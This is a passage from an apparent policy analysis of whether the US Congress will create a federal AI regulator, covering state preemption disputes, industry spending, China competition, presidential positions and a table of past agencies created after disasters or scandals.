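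Since then, the dispute over state laws has probably been the largest obstacle within Congress. Many Republicans and most large developers will accept federal rules only if they replace state ones, while many Democrats won't give up state protections for a federal law they consider weak. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so forcing preemption through without federal safeguards is very unpopular. Lieu has tried to use the dispute to argue for federal action by asking technology companies whether they want rules from 17 states or from Congress, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). That argument works only if companies expect states to keep passing laws, which Democratic gains in state governments in November make more likely.

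Industry opposition is harder to measure because companies disagree with one another. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* says that the industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Other legislators may have taken that as a warning. Still, industry money can't easily explain why so many members proposed new rules a few weeks before an election in which the industry was spending heavily.

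Competition with China affects which bills lawmakers consider safe to support. Liccardo says it is the argument he hears against safety rules, and Trump has warned that burdensome regulation could make the United States lose the technology race. The same concern has helped bills that restrict chip exports. It is therefore strongest as an argument against licensing and pauses, which would directly slow American developers, and much weaker against incident reports.

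The president's position matters more to an agency's chances than which party controls Congress. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024 but held no floor vote on a licensing agency, and the best-known proposals had sponsors from both parties. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing, and in November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence." However, he has also supported kill switches, so he might sign a narrow bill on emergencies.

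Some Democrats may also hesitate because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a powerful AI agency created in 2027 would answer to a president who has already tried to punish one developer. They could delay its licensing powers until after the 2028 election, but the public would have less protection in the meantime.

### When Congress has created regulators

Congress has set up several important agencies and boards after a disaster or scandal, usually within about two years.

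| Body | What prompted it | Time until the law | The president's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 | Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people | 26 months | Eisenhower asked Congress for it |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1972 | A national commission reported on household injuries in 1970 | 28 months | Nixon's administration preferred an office within a department, but he signed the bill |
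| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, 2002 | Enron collapsed in December 2001 | 8 months | Bush at first preferred a milder bill |
| Department of Homeland Security, 2002 | The attacks of September 11, 2001 | 14 months | Bush resisted the idea, then proposed his own version |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2010 | Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 | 22 months | Obama proposed it |

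Only the last of these laws passed while one party held the White House and both chambers, so divided government in 2027 would not necessarily prevent Congress from creating an AI regulator. But the president was willing to sign each law, and two presidents changed position as public pressure grew.

The table includes only successes. The consumer agency proposed in the 1970s failed, although it had public support and passed one chamber or the other several times. Senators filibustered it in 1972 and 1974, and President Ford threatened a veto. President Carter then endorsed it, but the House voted it down 227 to 189 in 1978 after a long business lobbying campaign. Supporters had cited many consumer complaints but no single disaster, and opponents could describe the agency as another layer of bureaucracy.

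The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less damage than most of the events in the table. Judging by those events, Congress might not create a dedicated AI agency until something worse happens. The most hopeful exception is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in response to an accumulation of ordinary injuries that officials had counted. The report behind it attributed about 30,000 deaths a year to accidents with household products. No federal office can yet compile a comparable record for frontier AI, because developers don't have to report most of their incidents to the federal government.
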